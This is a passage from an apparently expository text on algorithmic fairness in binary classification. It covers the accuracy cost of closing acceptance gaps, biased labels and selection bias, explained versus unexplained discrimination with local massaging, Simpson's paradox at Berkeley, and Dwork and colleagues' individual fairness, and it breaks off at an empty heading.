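| Method | Needs S in training? | Needs S at prediction? | Passes the twin test? | Closes the gap? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes with adjusted probabilities | Yes | Yes | Not in general | Yes, on the training data, but can overshoot |
| Separate naive Bayes models | Yes | Yes | Not in general | Yes, on the training data, but can overshoot |
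| Naive Bayes with a hidden label | Yes | Yes | Not in general | Only if its assumptions hold |
| Decision tree with changed splits | Yes | No | Yes | Not reliably |
| Decision tree with relabelled leaves | Yes, to choose the leaves | No | Yes | Yes, on the data used for relabelling |
| Prejudice remover | Yes | Yes | Not in general | Reduces it, more reliably if the penalty uses decisions |
| Covariance constraint | Yes | No | Yes | Often reduces it, without a guarantee |
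| Different cutoffs near the boundary | Yes, to choose the cutoffs | Yes | No, if the cutoffs affect matched people | Yes, if the developer chooses suitable cutoffs |
| Averaging out S | Yes | No | Yes | Not in general |
| Averaging with privatized S (2025) | Yes, in privatized form | No | Yes | Not in general |

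## How much accuracy does removing discrimination cost?

A short formula gives the minimum loss of accuracy from closing an acceptance gap, provided the recorded labels are correct. If the labels are biased, the formula only measures how far the new decisions differ from those labels, and closing the gap may even make decisions more accurate, depending on whose decisions change.

### The minimum cost

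Kamiran and Calders start with a perfect classifier, which reproduces every label in the data and therefore also the gap. Their first theorem states how much accuracy the best possible classifiers give up to reduce that gap:

loss of accuracy = min(share of b, share of w) × reduction in gap,

where b is the disadvantaged group and w the advantaged one. If the number of acceptances has to stay the same, the loss is

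2 × share of b × share of w × reduction in gap.

To prove the formulas, take n people, of whom n_b are women and n_w are men. Each changed decision lowers accuracy by 1/n. Accepting a woman whom the classifier previously rejected narrows the gap by 1/n_b, and rejecting a man whom it previously accepted narrows it by 1/n_w. The opposite changes would lower accuracy and widen the gap, so the best classifiers never make them. Each change narrows the gap more in the smaller group, so making all the changes there loses the least accuracy. Dividing the loss in accuracy by the reduction in the gap gives the first formula. If the number of acceptances is fixed, each newly accepted woman must be paired with a newly rejected man. Each pair lowers accuracy by 2/n and narrows the gap by 1/n_b + 1/n_w, which gives the second formula.

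For the ten job applicants, both formulas give an accuracy loss of 20 percentage points, or two labels in ten. The Census Income data has 16,192 women, 32,650 men and a gap of 19.45 points, so the loss is 6.4 points in the first case and 8.6 in the second. The first solution gives about 3,150 more women a positive label and doesn't change the men's labels. The second gives about 2,100 more women a positive label and changes as many men's labels from positive to negative.

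Removing discrimination lowers accuracy only slightly when one group is small. If a minority makes up 5% of applicants, closing a 20-point gap in acceptance rates lowers accuracy by only 1 point, or by 1.9 points if the number of acceptances is fixed. This is good for the minority, but it also means that overall accuracy is a poor measure of how a classifier treats them.

### Imperfect classifiers and scores

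A real classifier makes mistakes, so changing one of its decisions sometimes corrects an error. Kamiran and Calders's second theorem assumes that a developer picks the decisions to change at random, using only each person's group and prediction. If the classifier's accuracy is a, a random change makes a correct decision wrong with probability a and corrects a wrong one with probability 1 − a. The average loss per change is a − (1 − a) = 2a − 1, so both formulas are multiplied by 2a − 1. At 85% accuracy, the loss of accuracy is 70% of what it would be for a perfect classifier.

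Using scores to choose which decisions to change can lose less accuracy than changing them at random. Accepting rather than rejecting someone with a probability p of a positive label reduces the expected number of correct decisions by 1 − 2p. Applicant 7 has a score of 40%, so accepting her loses 0.2 of a correct decision on average, while accepting applicant 6, with 2%, loses 0.96. Rejecting applicant 4, who has 69%, loses 0.38. If these scores are accurate probabilities, swapping the decisions for applicants 4 and 7 reduces accuracy by an average of 5.8 percentage points among people like these ten. Larger corrections lose more accuracy per point of discrimination removed because the developer runs out of borderline cases. Kamiran and Calders tested three types of classifier on Census Income and found that separate cutoffs for men and women lost considerably less accuracy than random changes.

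Their own methods also lost less accuracy than random changes would have. Preferential sampling narrowed the decision tree's gap by 13 points and lowered its accuracy by 1.75 points. By the second theorem, achieving the same reduction through random changes to the original tree would have lowered accuracy by 3.1 points, or by 4.2 with a fixed number of acceptances.

Separate cutoffs use the sensitive attribute, so Kamiran and Calders treat them as an upper limit for methods that hide it. According to *ABCFair* (Defrance, Buyl and De Bie, 2024), Cruz and Hardt later found that correcting the data or the learning algorithm never gives a better compromise between accuracy and fairness than applying separate cutoffs to a model that is already among the best. If so, requiring a classifier to pass the twin test can reduce accuracy, because the most accurate way to close a gap may treat a man and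 a woman with the same score differently.

Comparing methods by accuracy and gap alone can mislead, because a method can look fairer simply by accepting fewer people. Žliobaitė (2015) argues in *On the relation between accuracy and fairness in binary classification* that comparisons must account for the share of positive predictions.

The theorems also describe the best classifiers, and most real ones can be improved. *Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent* (2026), a study of property tax assessments, cites research in which collecting more data, or accounting for bias in existing data, improved both accuracy and fairness. Fairness in this literature usually means similar error rates across groups, so these gains may not extend to the acceptance gap.

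### Accuracy against biased labels

In the first theorem, every departure from the labels counts as a mistake, even if a prejudiced employer assigned the labels. *Emergent Unfairness in Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Off Research* (2021) criticizes researchers on this trade-off for examining their measures of accuracy far less than their measures of fairness.

Three of the ten applicants are rejected women and four are accepted men, so twelve swaps would close the gap. All twelve give 80% accuracy on the employer's labels. But suppose we knew who deserved the job. The table compares the employer's decisions with the swap that massaging makes, which accepts applicant 7 and rejects applicant 4.

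| Whom the employer misjudged | Accuracy of the employer's decisions | Accuracy after swapping 4 and 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 100% | 80% |
| Applicants 4 and 7 | 80% | 100% |
| Applicants 4 and 6 | 80% | 80% |
| Applicants 2 and 6 | 80% | 60% |

In the last three rows, three men and three women deserve the job, so correct decisions would leave no gap between men and women. Even so, closing the gap in the actual decisions can raise accuracy by 20 points, leave it unchanged or lower it by 20 points.

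Dutta, Wei and colleagues (2019), in *Is There a Trade-Off Between Fairness and Accuracy?*, prove that there is always some "ideal" distribution of the data on which the best accuracy and the best fairness can be achieved together, even if the same classifier shows a trade-off on the data at hand. They conclude that we should measure accuracy against ideal, unbiased data. I think that's right where the labels are prejudiced, but the proof doesn't establish which ideal distribution is the true one. For each of the twelve swaps, we can imagine a set of deserved outcomes that would make it perfect.

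*Don't Throw it Away!* (2022) gives a small example with simulated data, where the true outcomes are known. A decision-maker wants people with the potential for a successful career but can observe only a biased stand-in, such as university grades. The fair method did worse than an ordinary model when measured against the stand-in, but when measured against true potential it did about as well and discriminated much less.

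### A fair world behind the data

*How to be fair?* (Favier, Calders and colleagues, 2023) turns this idea into a framework. The framework assumes that a biased process produces the recorded data from a fair world that nobody can observe directly. A good method uses those data to learn a model that would be accurate in the fair world. Fairness is then no longer a legal constraint that competes with accuracy, but the developer has to make assumptions about the fair world and the bias.

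They consider two kinds of fair world. In one, both groups have the same rate of positive labels. In the other, which they call "We're All Equal", people with the same features have the same chance of a positive label regardless of group, but the groups' overall rates may differ. The second condition applies Žliobaitė's formula for the twin test to the labels.

They also define two kinds of bias:

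- Label bias changes some people's labels, with a probability that depends only on their group and their true label. Everything else in the data stays the same.
- Selection bias leaves some people out of the data, again with a probability that depends only on their group and their true label.

Their example of label bias is an American health care algorithm that used the cost of care to estimate the need for it, although less money had historically been spent on black patients with the same needs. They give the Dutch childcare benefits scandal as a possible example of selection bias, because the tax administration's data relied heavily on tips from citizens, who may have been quicker to report foreigners than Dutch people for the same fraud.

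The type of bias determines whether closing the gap is the right correction. Suppose 600 men and 600 women apply for a job, and half of each group have a degree. In each group, 240 of the 300 people with a degree are suitable, as are 60 of the 300 without one. A fair classifier accepts everyone with a degree, so it accepts half the men and half the women. Now suppose bias causes half of the suitable women to be either labelled unsuitable or left out of the data.

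| Bias | Women in the data | Labelled suitable | Accepted by the fair classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 600 | 300 (50%) | 300 (50%) |
| Label bias | 600 | 150 (25%) | 300 (50%) |
| Selection bias | 450 | 150 (33%) | 180 (40%) |

Under label bias, the fair classifier still has no gap in the recorded data, so a developer who requires a gap of zero can find it. That requirement isn't enough to identify it, because many other classifiers also have no gap. But this kind of label bias doesn't depend on features, so women with a degree are still labeled positive more often than women without one, and the developer can use the data to tell which women to prefer.

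Under selection bias, the fair classifier appears to have a gap of 10 points. To close it, a developer could also accept one in six women without a degree. The classifier would then accept 225 of the 450 women in the data, or 50%. Among all 600 women, however, it would accept 350, or 58%, compared with 50% of the men. Favier and colleagues prove a general version of this result for average predicted probabilities. If selection bias harms only one group, the fair model's gap in the recorded data doesn't shrink to zero, however much data there is, unless the features carry no information about the label in that group.

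Closing the gap can also be wrong when the labels are biased, if the groups would still have unequal rates without that bias. One of their invented datasets shows this. The last column gives what would have happened if women had succeeded at the same rate as men with the same degree.

| Highest degree | Men accepted | Women accepted | Women at the men's rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bachelor's | 0 of 10 | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
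| Master's | 24 of 32 | 4 of 8 | 6 of 8 |
| Doctorate | 21 of 21 | 6 of 9 | 9 of 9 |
| All | 45 of 63 (71%) | 10 of 37 (27%) | 15 of 37 (41%) |

At every level of education, women succeed two-thirds as often as men. This fits a "We're All Equal" world in which the employer turned away one in three suitable women. Undoing that bias would reduce the gap from 44 points to 31, so a developer who forced it to zero would overcorrect by 31 points. The data also rule out a world with equal rates and label bias alone. The men's labels cannot have been randomly changed, because all the men with doctorates succeeded and all those with only a bachelor's degree failed. Two-thirds of women with doctorates succeeded, so at least two-thirds of suitable women must have kept their positive labels. That means at most 15 of the 37 women were suitable, too few to match the men's rate.

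Such checks can rule out a combination of assumptions but can't prove one. They also need accurate probabilities for every combination of features and group, and they are valid only if the bias doesn't depend on the features. This condition fails, for example, when a manager's prejudice affects only borderline candidates.

### Simulated tests of the fair world

Wick and colleagues had already tested the idea by simulation in 2019. According to *How to be fair?*, they generated fair data, added increasing amounts of label or selection bias, and evaluated six models on both biased and unbiased test data. On the unbiased data, fairer models were also more accurate. But under selection bias, the only fairness-aware model that met its target was one that could measure its gap on an extra unbiased sample, which developers rarely have.

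Favier and colleagues ran similar simulations with equal rates in the fair world. Adversarial debiasing, which trains a classifier against a second model trained to identify each person's group, performed best under label bias but performed poorly under selection bias, as their theory predicts.

Reweighing should do the opposite, because its weights reverse selection bias as long as the overall share of positive labels is unchanged. In the example with 450 recorded women, reweighing gives men and women with the same education the same weighted odds of being suitable. But in the simulations, it did worse than expected under selection bias. Favier and colleagues are not sure why, but suspect that their random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, responds too weakly to weights.

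### Real exam results and biased guesses

Simulated bias is only as realistic as the assumptions behind it. In *Targeted Approaches Against Discrimination*, Lenders (2024) describes a dataset of 856 real high school students, each with a fair and a biased label, which was first published with Calders in 2023. The fair label is whether the student passed an exam. For the biased label, volunteers read profiles with eight facts about each student, such as study time and alcohol consumption, then ranked eight students at a time and guessed their grades. Some volunteers first saw material suggesting that boys do worse at school. In a pilot study, volunteers gave some students lower grades when the same profile described a boy instead of a girl.

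Lenders turned the guesses into pass-or-fail predictions by counting the two lowest-ranked students in each set of eight as fails and the two highest as passes.

| | Girls | Boys |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the exam | 361 of 428 (84%) | 346 of 428 (81%) |
| Predicted to pass | 324 of 428 (76%) | 248 of 428 (58%) |
| Predicted to fail, among those who passed | 54 of 361 (15%) | 105 of 346 (30%) |

The gap was 3.5 points in the exam results and almost 18 in the volunteers' guesses. Not every wrong guess reflects prejudice, since nobody could reliably predict an exam result from eight facts. The exam results are much better evidence of who could pass than the guesses are, although they aren't fair in every sense, because some students may have had better support at home.

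Lenders trained classifiers on the guesses, using four methods for reducing discrimination, and tested them on the exam results. Massaging and a method that repeatedly retrains a classifier with different penalties for errors both narrowed the gap but did poorly on accuracy. Lenders calls this "window dressing", because more boys received a positive prediction but not necessarily the boys who would pass. The method of Luong, Ruggieri and Turini, which looks for people who fared worse than similar counterparts, was more promising, especially with logistic regression. Testing on the guesses would have led to quite different conclusions about which methods work.

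Defrance and colleagues later used the same students' data in a benchmark of ten methods, but they caution that datasets with both kinds of labels are rare and often small. Lenders's results come from just one such dataset, so they are better evidence that the choice of labels matters than that any one method is best.

### Who gains and who loses

We can work out from Lenders's counts how closing the gap could affect these students. Making the predicted pass rates equal without changing the total number of predicted passes means promoting 38 boys and demoting 38 girls. Promoting 76 boys alone would also make the rates equal. Either change would lower accuracy by 8.9 points when measured against the volunteers' guesses, as the first theorem implies. When measured against the exam results, the effect on accuracy depends on which students are promoted or demoted.

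| Change to the guesses | Accuracy if students are picked at random | Accuracy if students are picked perfectly |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78.6% | 78.6% |
| Promote 38 boys, demote 38 girls | 75.4% | 82.6% |
| Promote 76 boys | 80.1% | 87.5% |

Demoting girls lowers accuracy because only 17 of the 324 girls whom the volunteers expected to pass actually failed. Even the best choice of 38 girls to demote would therefore include 21 who passed. The number of students predicted to pass also doesn't need to stay fixed, because any number of students can pass an exam. Keeping it fixed preserves another of the volunteers' errors, since they expected 67% of students to pass and 83% did.

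The gap between boys and girls also hides differences within each group. Among students with very high alcohol consumption, the volunteers wrongly predicted failure for 37% of the girls and 34% of the boys. This group had 148 boys and only 43 girls, so the errors disadvantage boys overall. A method that treats girls as the advantaged group is not designed to promote the 16 heavy-drinking girls whom the volunteers misjudged. Massaging could even harm girls like them, because it demotes the girls with the lowest scores among those predicted to pass.

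## Which differences between groups can be justified?

If women mostly apply to a university's most competitive programme, the university will admit a smaller share of women than of men even if it treats every applicant alike. Closing the whole acceptance gap would mean favouring women within each programme. Žliobaitė and colleagues therefore divide the gap into two parts. The explained difference comes from a feature that counts as a legitimate reason for different outcomes, such as the choice of programme. The rest is the unexplained difference, which they call "bad discrimination", and they want to remove only this part.

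### Dividing the gap

The division is a subtraction:

unexplained difference = total gap − explained difference.

The explained difference is the gap that would remain if men and women who chose the same programme had the same chance of admission. Let e₁, e₂ and so on be the programmes, and let m and f stand for men and women. Then

explained difference = Σ [P(eᵢ | m) − P(eᵢ | f)] · P*(+ | eᵢ).

The bracket states how much more common programme eᵢ is among men than among women. P*(+ | eᵢ) is the reference acceptance rate, the share of that programme's applicants whom an unbiased university would have admitted. Nobody can observe this rate if the university was biased, so Žliobaitė and colleagues estimate it by averaging the men's and women's actual rates:

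P*(+ | eᵢ) = [P(+ | eᵢ, m) + P(+ | eᵢ, f)] / 2.

They invent two sets of admissions data, each with 1,000 male and 1,000 female applicants. In both, most women apply for medicine and most men for computer science.

| | Women, medicine | Men, medicine | Women, computer science | Men, computer science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 800 | 200 | 200 | 800 |
| Admitted by a fair university | 160 (20%) | 40 (20%) | 80 (40%) | 320 (40%) |
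| Admitted by a biased university | 120 (15%) | 50 (25%) | 70 (35%) | 360 (45%) |

The fair university admits 36% of the men and 24% of the women, a gap of 12 percentage points. The reference rates for the two programmes are 20% and 40%, so the explained difference is (0.2 − 0.8) × 20% + (0.8 − 0.2) × 40% = 12 points, which means the choice of programme explains the whole gap.

The biased university admits 41% of the men and 19% of the women, a gap of 22 points. The averages are again 20% and 40%, so 12 points are explained and 10 are not. These 10 points match the gap between men's and women's chances inside the programmes. In general, with averages as reference rates, the unexplained difference is a weighted average of the gaps inside the programmes. Each programme's weight is the average of the share of men and the share of women who chose it.

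### How the reference rate affects the answer

An analyst could instead use the biased university's actual admission rates, 17% for medicine and 43% for computer science. (The paper once gives 44% for computer science, which doesn't match its table.) The explained difference then rises to 0.6 × (43% − 17%) = 15.6 points, and the unexplained difference falls to 6.4 points.

Žliobaitė and colleagues reject these rates because the bias has distorted them. Women make up 80% of the applicants for medicine, so prejudice against women lowers medicine's overall acceptance rate and makes it look more selective than it is. Anyone who relies on that rate will mistake part of the effect of prejudice for a difference in standards.

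But averaging also has a drawback, because it changes the number of people each programme admits. At 20% and 40%, medicine would admit 200 people instead of 170, and computer science 400 instead of 430. If medicine has exactly 170 places, an unbiased university would also have admitted 17% of its applicants, and 6.4 points is the right figure. Žliobaitė and colleagues accept that the choice depends on the situation. They think a fixed standard suits loans and salaries, where people are assessed one by one, and a fixed number of places may suit scholarships, jobs and university admissions. This is slightly awkward because their own example uses averaging for university admissions.

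Averaging also assumes that the bias helped men as much as it hurt women. Suppose the university was biased only in medicine, where it admitted 25% of the men and 15% of the women. In computer science it admitted 40% of both. The total gap is 17 percentage points. The unexplained part is 8 points if the men's rate in medicine was the correct one, 2 if the women's rate was, and 5 if we use the average of the two.

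### Berkeley and Simpson's paradox

The total difference can even favour the group that is discriminated against. Suppose the biased university keeps its four acceptance rates, but 800 of the women now apply for computer science and 800 of the men for medicine. It then admits 31% of the women and 29% of the men, so women seem slightly favoured. The explained difference is −12 points, but the unexplained difference is still 10 points, because a woman's chances in either programme are 10 points lower than a man's.

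Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. A relation that holds within every group changes direction when the groups are combined. The most famous example is graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley, in 1973. According to *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* (2020), 8,442 men and 4,321 women applied, and Berkeley admitted 44% of the men and 35% of the women, which looked like bias against women. *On conditional parity as a notion of non-discrimination in machine learning* (Ritov, Sun and Zhao, 2017) recounts that Bickel, Hammel and O'Connell compared applicants within departments and found a small but statistically significant bias in favour of women. Women had tended to apply to departments that were hard for anyone to get into. *FairTest* (2015), which describes a tool for finding such associations, also examined Berkeley data by department. The only department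 with a significant gap favoured women, and the overall difference within departments was not significant.

Žliobaitė and colleagues conclude that there was no discrimination at Berkeley. The evidence supports only the narrower claim that departments did not generally reject women at a higher rate than men. It doesn't show why women chose the crowded departments, or why those departments had so few places for so many applicants.

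### Local massaging and local sampling

Žliobaitė and colleagues adapt massaging and preferential sampling to remove only the unexplained difference. Their local versions of these methods divide the training data by the explaining feature, then correct each part separately until men and women both have the reference rate.

At the biased university, local massaging changes 40 women's labels in medicine to positive and 10 men's to negative, which brings both rates to 20%. In computer science, it changes 10 women's labels to positive and 40 men's to negative, which brings both rates to 40%. The developer trains a separate ranker for each programme to choose whose labels to change. The corrected data still have an overall gap of 12 points between men and women. Ordinary massaging would change 220 labels instead of 100 and leave 30% of each sex with a positive label.

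To reach the same rates, local preferential sampling has to duplicate 40 of the women who got into medicine and drop 40 of those who didn't. (The paper's pseudocode uses half these numbers, which would close only half the gap within each programme.)

Equal admission rates for men and women within each programme don't rule out discrimination. A classifier that doesn't receive sex could learn to admit 17% of applicants to medicine and 43% of applicants to computer science, regardless of sex. The total gap between men and women would then be 15.6 points, 3.6 more than the choice of programme explains. This is the redlining effect, and to prevent it the local methods also fix the rate for each programme. An auditor who recalculates the reference rates from the classifier's own decisions would get 17% and 43%, and would miss the 3.6 points.

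Closing the whole gap can create a new bias. Suppose a developer applies ordinary massaging to the fair university's records, promoting 60 women and demoting 60 men. If these changes are spread evenly over the applicants, women's acceptance rates rise to 26% in medicine and 46% in computer science, while men's fall to 14% and 34%. The total gap is now zero, but men's acceptance rates are 12 percentage points lower than women's in both programmes.

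### Results on census data

Žliobaitė and colleagues found the same effect in real data, using 15,696 people from the Adult dataset and 60,420 records from the Dutch census. They treated one feature at a time as the explanation for the gap between men and women, and trained decision trees on the corrected data.

On the Adult data, ordinary massaging and preferential sampling worked well when the aim was to remove the whole gap. But when marital status counted as an explanation, both methods produced clear reverse discrimination: men fared worse than women with the same marital status. The same happened on a smaller scale with age and weekly working hours. On the Dutch data, both methods also overcorrected when education level was the explanation.

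The local methods brought the unexplained difference in the Adult data close to zero in every case except local massaging with the feature "relationship". They did less well on the Dutch data, where few features are strongly correlated with sex. Žliobaitė and colleagues say they designed the methods mainly for strong correlations. Accuracy fell by at most 5%, measured against the original labels, which still contained the bias.

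How much of the gap between men and women in the Adult data needed correcting depended heavily on the attribute chosen to explain it. Race explained none of the gap, because it is hardly related to sex. "Relationship" explained much of it, but mostly because the entries "husband" and "wife" reveal a person's sex.

### Several explanations at once

Working hours and experience may both justify a difference in salary. One way to allow for both is to compare men and women within each combination, such as long hours and little experience. But each added feature makes the groups smaller. With enough features, everyone is alone in a group, and the measured discrimination is zero because there is nobody to compare them with.

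Even one feature can cause this problem. Suppose we use job type to explain the 40-point gap among the ten job applicants. No man applied for a job in education, so there is no men's acceptance rate to put into the average, and we can't tell from the data which group the unexplained difference favours. It is −15 points, in favour of women, if the employer would have rejected all such men, and +15 points, in favour of men, if it would have accepted them all.

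In *An exploration of algorithmic discrimination in data and classification*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2018) found that measured discrimination fell in four datasets as the number of explaining features grew. They consider this reasonable because more features can justify more of the difference. But their scoring also lowers the measure, because they assign zero to any group in which one side is missing. More features make the groups smaller, and small groups are more often one-sided. Small groups can also produce extreme scores. One group of five people in the German Credit data had a gap of 100 points because all three people on one side had a positive label and neither of the two on the other side did.

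Žliobaitė and colleagues deal with this by forming larger groups of broadly similar people. In an experiment on the Adult data, they clustered people into 5 to 16 groups without using sex, income or the features most closely tied to sex. The ordinary methods again overcorrected, while the local ones removed the unexplained difference fairly accurately. The researchers did not look for the best way to form the groups.

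*FairMod* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2018) allows several explaining features and several sensitive attributes together. Its method leaves the classifier unchanged and calculates how many predictions to reverse in each group so that the gaps by sex, ethnicity and other sensitive attributes all stay below a chosen limit. This avoids closing one gap by widening another, as massaging did for the ten applicants. The method also tries to reverse few predictions, preferably wrong ones. A solution always exists, but only because the method can reject everyone in a group if necessary.

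### From demographic parity to matched people

Researchers now usually state the requirement as conditional demographic parity. For a set of accepted explanations R, it demands that

P(ŷ = + | m, R = r) = P(ŷ = + | f, R = r) for every value r,

where ŷ is the prediction. *Auditing and Enforcing Conditional Fairness via Optimal Transport* (2024) traces the idea to the journal version of Žliobaitė and colleagues' work and applies it only to values of R that occur in both groups. For the ten job applicants, that would leave out education, and with it three of the five women.

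The criterion depends on which features are in R. If R is empty, the criterion is demographic parity, which requires the total gap to be zero. If R contains every feature except the sensitive attribute, men and women with identical features must have the same chance of success, which is Žliobaitė's formula for the twin test. In *A clarification of the nuances in the fairness metrics landscape*, Castelnovo, Crupi and colleagues (2022) place these two criteria at opposite ends of a line, with the other choices of R in between. They conclude that group fairness and individual fairness don't conflict in general. People who seem to disagree about which one to use actually disagree about which features may justify a difference.

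The rule that rejects everyone who applies for a job in education shows how much the measured discrimination depends on R. The rule has a gap of 60 points between the sexes. With no accepted explanation, all 60 points count as discrimination. Accepting ethnicity as an explanation changes nothing, because the men and women in the table have the same ethnic mix. Accepting job type reduces the unexplained difference to zero, and it stays at zero when all the other features are added. Liu and colleagues prove more generally that, under a measure like theirs, a classifier that uses only accepted explanations never discriminates.

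Castelnovo and colleagues used classifiers trained on the Adult data to compare three points on the line. In the middle case, they treated marital status as the explanation for differences between groups.

| Requirement | Women's acceptance rate as a share of men's | Decisions that stay the same if sex changes |
|---|---|---|
| The classifier does not use sex | 33% | 100% |
| Equal rates given marital status | 38% | 89% |
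| Equal rates overall | 84% | 78% |

Moving towards overall equality narrowed the difference between the groups and made more decisions depend on sex. Allowing differences explained by marital status barely improved on ignoring sex altogether, as expected, because marital status explains so much of the gap. These classifiers used sex to equalize the rates, so the last column partly reflects that choice of method.

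A classifier can meet one requirement without meeting another, so the line does not run from weak requirements to strong ones. The fair university has equal rates within each programme but not overall. Liu and colleagues give an example of the reverse, in which 20% of the women and 20% of the men have a high income. In one sector, women are 22 percentage points more likely than men to have a high income, and in the other they are 24 points less likely. Even the unexplained difference is only about half a point here, because it averages the two sectors, so the sectors have to be checked separately.

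The best point on the line depends on the decision. Ritov and colleagues think demographic parity suits places at state secondary schools, which all local families have an equal claim to and schools often allocate by lottery. They think it suits cannabis charges less well. In Washington State, black adults were 2.8 times as likely as white adults to face a misdemeanour charge. This ratio alone does not show that the police targeted black adults, because cannabis use might also differ between the groups.

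### When the explanation is itself unfair

All of this assumes that the explaining feature does not itself reflect unfair treatment, but it may. Castelnovo and colleagues imagine a bank that compares men and women with the same credit rating. If the rating system is biased against men, they pay higher interest, find it harder to repay and end up with even lower ratings. The bank could then treat men and women with the same rating alike and still disadvantage men because of the original bias. Treating people with the same CV equally raises a similar worry if women had fewer chances to build a strong one.

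Conditioning on a feature also lets a decision maker "game the system", as *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020) warns. For example, a university that wanted fewer women could cut places in medicine, the programme women prefer. Men and women who applied for medicine would still have equal chances of admission, and the formula would count the whole resulting gap as explained. Žliobaitė and colleagues rule out such cases by assumption. Their method is valid only if the past bias consisted of treating men and women differently within each programme, without any redlining in the original decisions.

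*Fairness-Aware Insurance Pricing* (2025) requires a permitted feature to reflect genuine differences in risk and not to act as a proxy for a protected attribute. This rule must still allow some correlation with the attribute. An uncorrelated feature is equally common in both groups, so every bracket in the formula is zero and the feature explains none of the gap. Because any feature that can explain a gap also carries information about group membership, someone has to judge why it predicts the outcome and whether people should bear the consequences in order to separate a good reason from a mere proxy.

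Žliobaitė and colleagues reply that law or domain experts must choose the explaining features, and that the method only applies their choice. Kamiran and Žliobaitė (2013) start from the same condition in *Explainable and Non-explainable Discrimination in Classification*. *Compatibility of Fairness Metrics with EU Non-Discrimination Laws* (2023) reports a proposal that courts should choose the features case by case, which would bring the calculation closer to a legal inquiry into justification.

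This is a good reply to anyone who expects the formula alone to determine what is fair. It is a weaker reply to the objection about past discrimination, because experts can also approve a feature that past discrimination has shaped. *Who Should Be Generated?* (2026) makes a similar point, that mathematics cannot justify the choice of conditioning variables and that these variables can encode historical unfairness. An expert who accepts the choice of programme as a reason will find 10 points of discrimination at the biased university, while one who thinks the university steered women into medicine may count all 22. If the university publishes only the 10-point figure, it is assuming that the choice of programme is an acceptable reason.

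## What is it for two people to differ only in a sensitive attribute?

Calders and Žliobaitė's definition and the twin test both compare people who differ only in a sensitive attribute. But attributes such as sex and ethnicity can affect much of the rest of a person's record. Where employers hire men sooner, for example, a woman would probably have more work experience if she had been a man. Her "twin" could therefore be a man with her record or the man she would have been, and these two comparisons can lead to opposite conclusions about the same classifier. A third approach is to let someone decide how similar any two people are. *Data Quality in Edge Machine Learning* (2024) describes all three approaches and considers matching people only on their recorded features too permissive, because some of these features can be proxies for the sensitive attribute.

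### Changing one field of a record

The twin test changes only the entry for the sensitive attribute. This requires no theory of how society works, but it can produce records that describe nobody. For example, changing the sex of someone listed as "husband" in the Adult data produces a record of a female husband.

The classifier's answer for a female husband may depend more on the type of model than on how the model treats women. Suppose all the husbands in the training data are men, and a decision tree first splits on whether someone is a husband. Every training record on the husband branch is male, so the algorithm never splits that branch by sex. The tree gives the female husband the same answer as the male one and passes the test, even if it favours husbands over wives. An ordinary linear regression adds the same amount to every man's score, so it gives the two husbands different scores,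 although the training data contained no female husbands.

An auditor could sensibly change "husband" to "wife" as well, but the two records would then differ in two fields, and it is unclear where to stop. Men in the Adult data work six hours a week more than women on average, so the auditor might also subtract six hours. Changing "husband" to "wife" just keeps the record consistent, while changing the hours requires a claim about how this person's life would have gone. *A Proof System with Causal Labels (Part II)* (2025) discusses a 27-year-old man with a 60% chance of a loan and asks whether a woman in his place would have had the same chance. Changing only his recorded gender is not enough to answer this, because gender influences other features, directly and indirectly.

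### Deciding how similar people are

Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, start from the principle that a classifier should treat similar people similarly. This became known as individual fairness. For a given task, they assume a number d(x, y) that measures how different persons x and y are. The classifier M gives each person a probability of each outcome, and it must satisfy

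D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y) for every pair x and y.

D measures how far apart the two people's probabilities are. If the only outcomes are acceptance and rejection, D can be the difference between their chances of acceptance. For example, if two applicants are at distance 0.1 and one has a 70% chance, the other's chance must be between 60% and 80%.

The definition uses chances because a yes-or-no rule jumps from 0% to 100% at its cutoff. Suppose a university sets the distance between applicants whose test scores are one point apart at 0.01. Their chances of acceptance may then differ by at most one percentage point, so the university can't accept everyone who scores above 70 and reject everyone else, because applicants with 70 and 71 points would get opposite answers. Using the same cutoff for everyone passes the twin test but violates this stricter requirement, although many applicants would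 probably prefer a cutoff to a lottery.

The twin test is the special case in which people who match on everything except the sensitive attribute are at distance zero and all other pairs are at distance one. Matched people must then have equal chances, while the chances of any other pair can differ by any amount. Dwork and colleagues explicitly allow two different people to be at distance zero, although two different points in geometry can't be. *Machine learning fairness notions* accordingly says that their definition generalizes causal discrimination, which asks whether a decision changes when only the sensitive attribute does.

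But the formula does not require matched people to be at distance zero. Dwork and colleagues imagine a minority whose most talented students go into science and engineering and whose less talented ones go into finance, while the rest of the population does the reverse. An organisation that ignores group membership and looks for people with a background in economics will pick the less talented members of the minority. A good measure of talent would place a minority engineer near a majority financier, and a classifier that followed it would fail the twin test. This is why their title includes the word "awareness".

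### When individual fairness closes the acceptance gap

An individually fair classifier can still accept one group more often than another. Dwork and colleagues prove that if no two people are more than 1 apart, the largest possible gap in acceptance rates equals the earthmover distance between the groups. For men and women, this is the smallest average distance we would have to move the men's features to make their distribution match the women's. Individual fairness therefore guarantees demographic parity only if the earthmover distance is zero.

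The ten job applicants can illustrate this with three simple choices of d.

| Distance between two applicants | Earthmover distance between men and women | Largest possible acceptance gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0 if they have the same ethnicity, otherwise 1 | 0 | 0 points |
| 0 if they want the same type of job, otherwise 0.5 | 0.3 | 30 points |
| 0 if they want the same type of job, otherwise 1 | 0.6 | 60 points |

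If only ethnicity counts, the gap in acceptance rates between men and women has to be zero, because three of the five men and three of the five women are natives. If job type counts fully, the earthmover distance between the two groups is 60%, because three of the women and none of the men applied for jobs in education. The gap can then be as large as 60 points, which happens if the rule rejects everyone who applied for a job in education and accepts everyone else.

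When two groups are far apart, requiring both parity and individual fairness may force a classifier to treat nearly everyone alike. Dwork and colleagues therefore propose a form of affirmative action that still requires similar people to be treated similarly within each group but relaxes this requirement between groups. They also consider changing the distance measure d so that the strongest members of a disadvantaged group count as similar to the strongest members of the other group. This makes sense if the original measure misses potential that people had no chance to develop.

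### Who chooses the distance?

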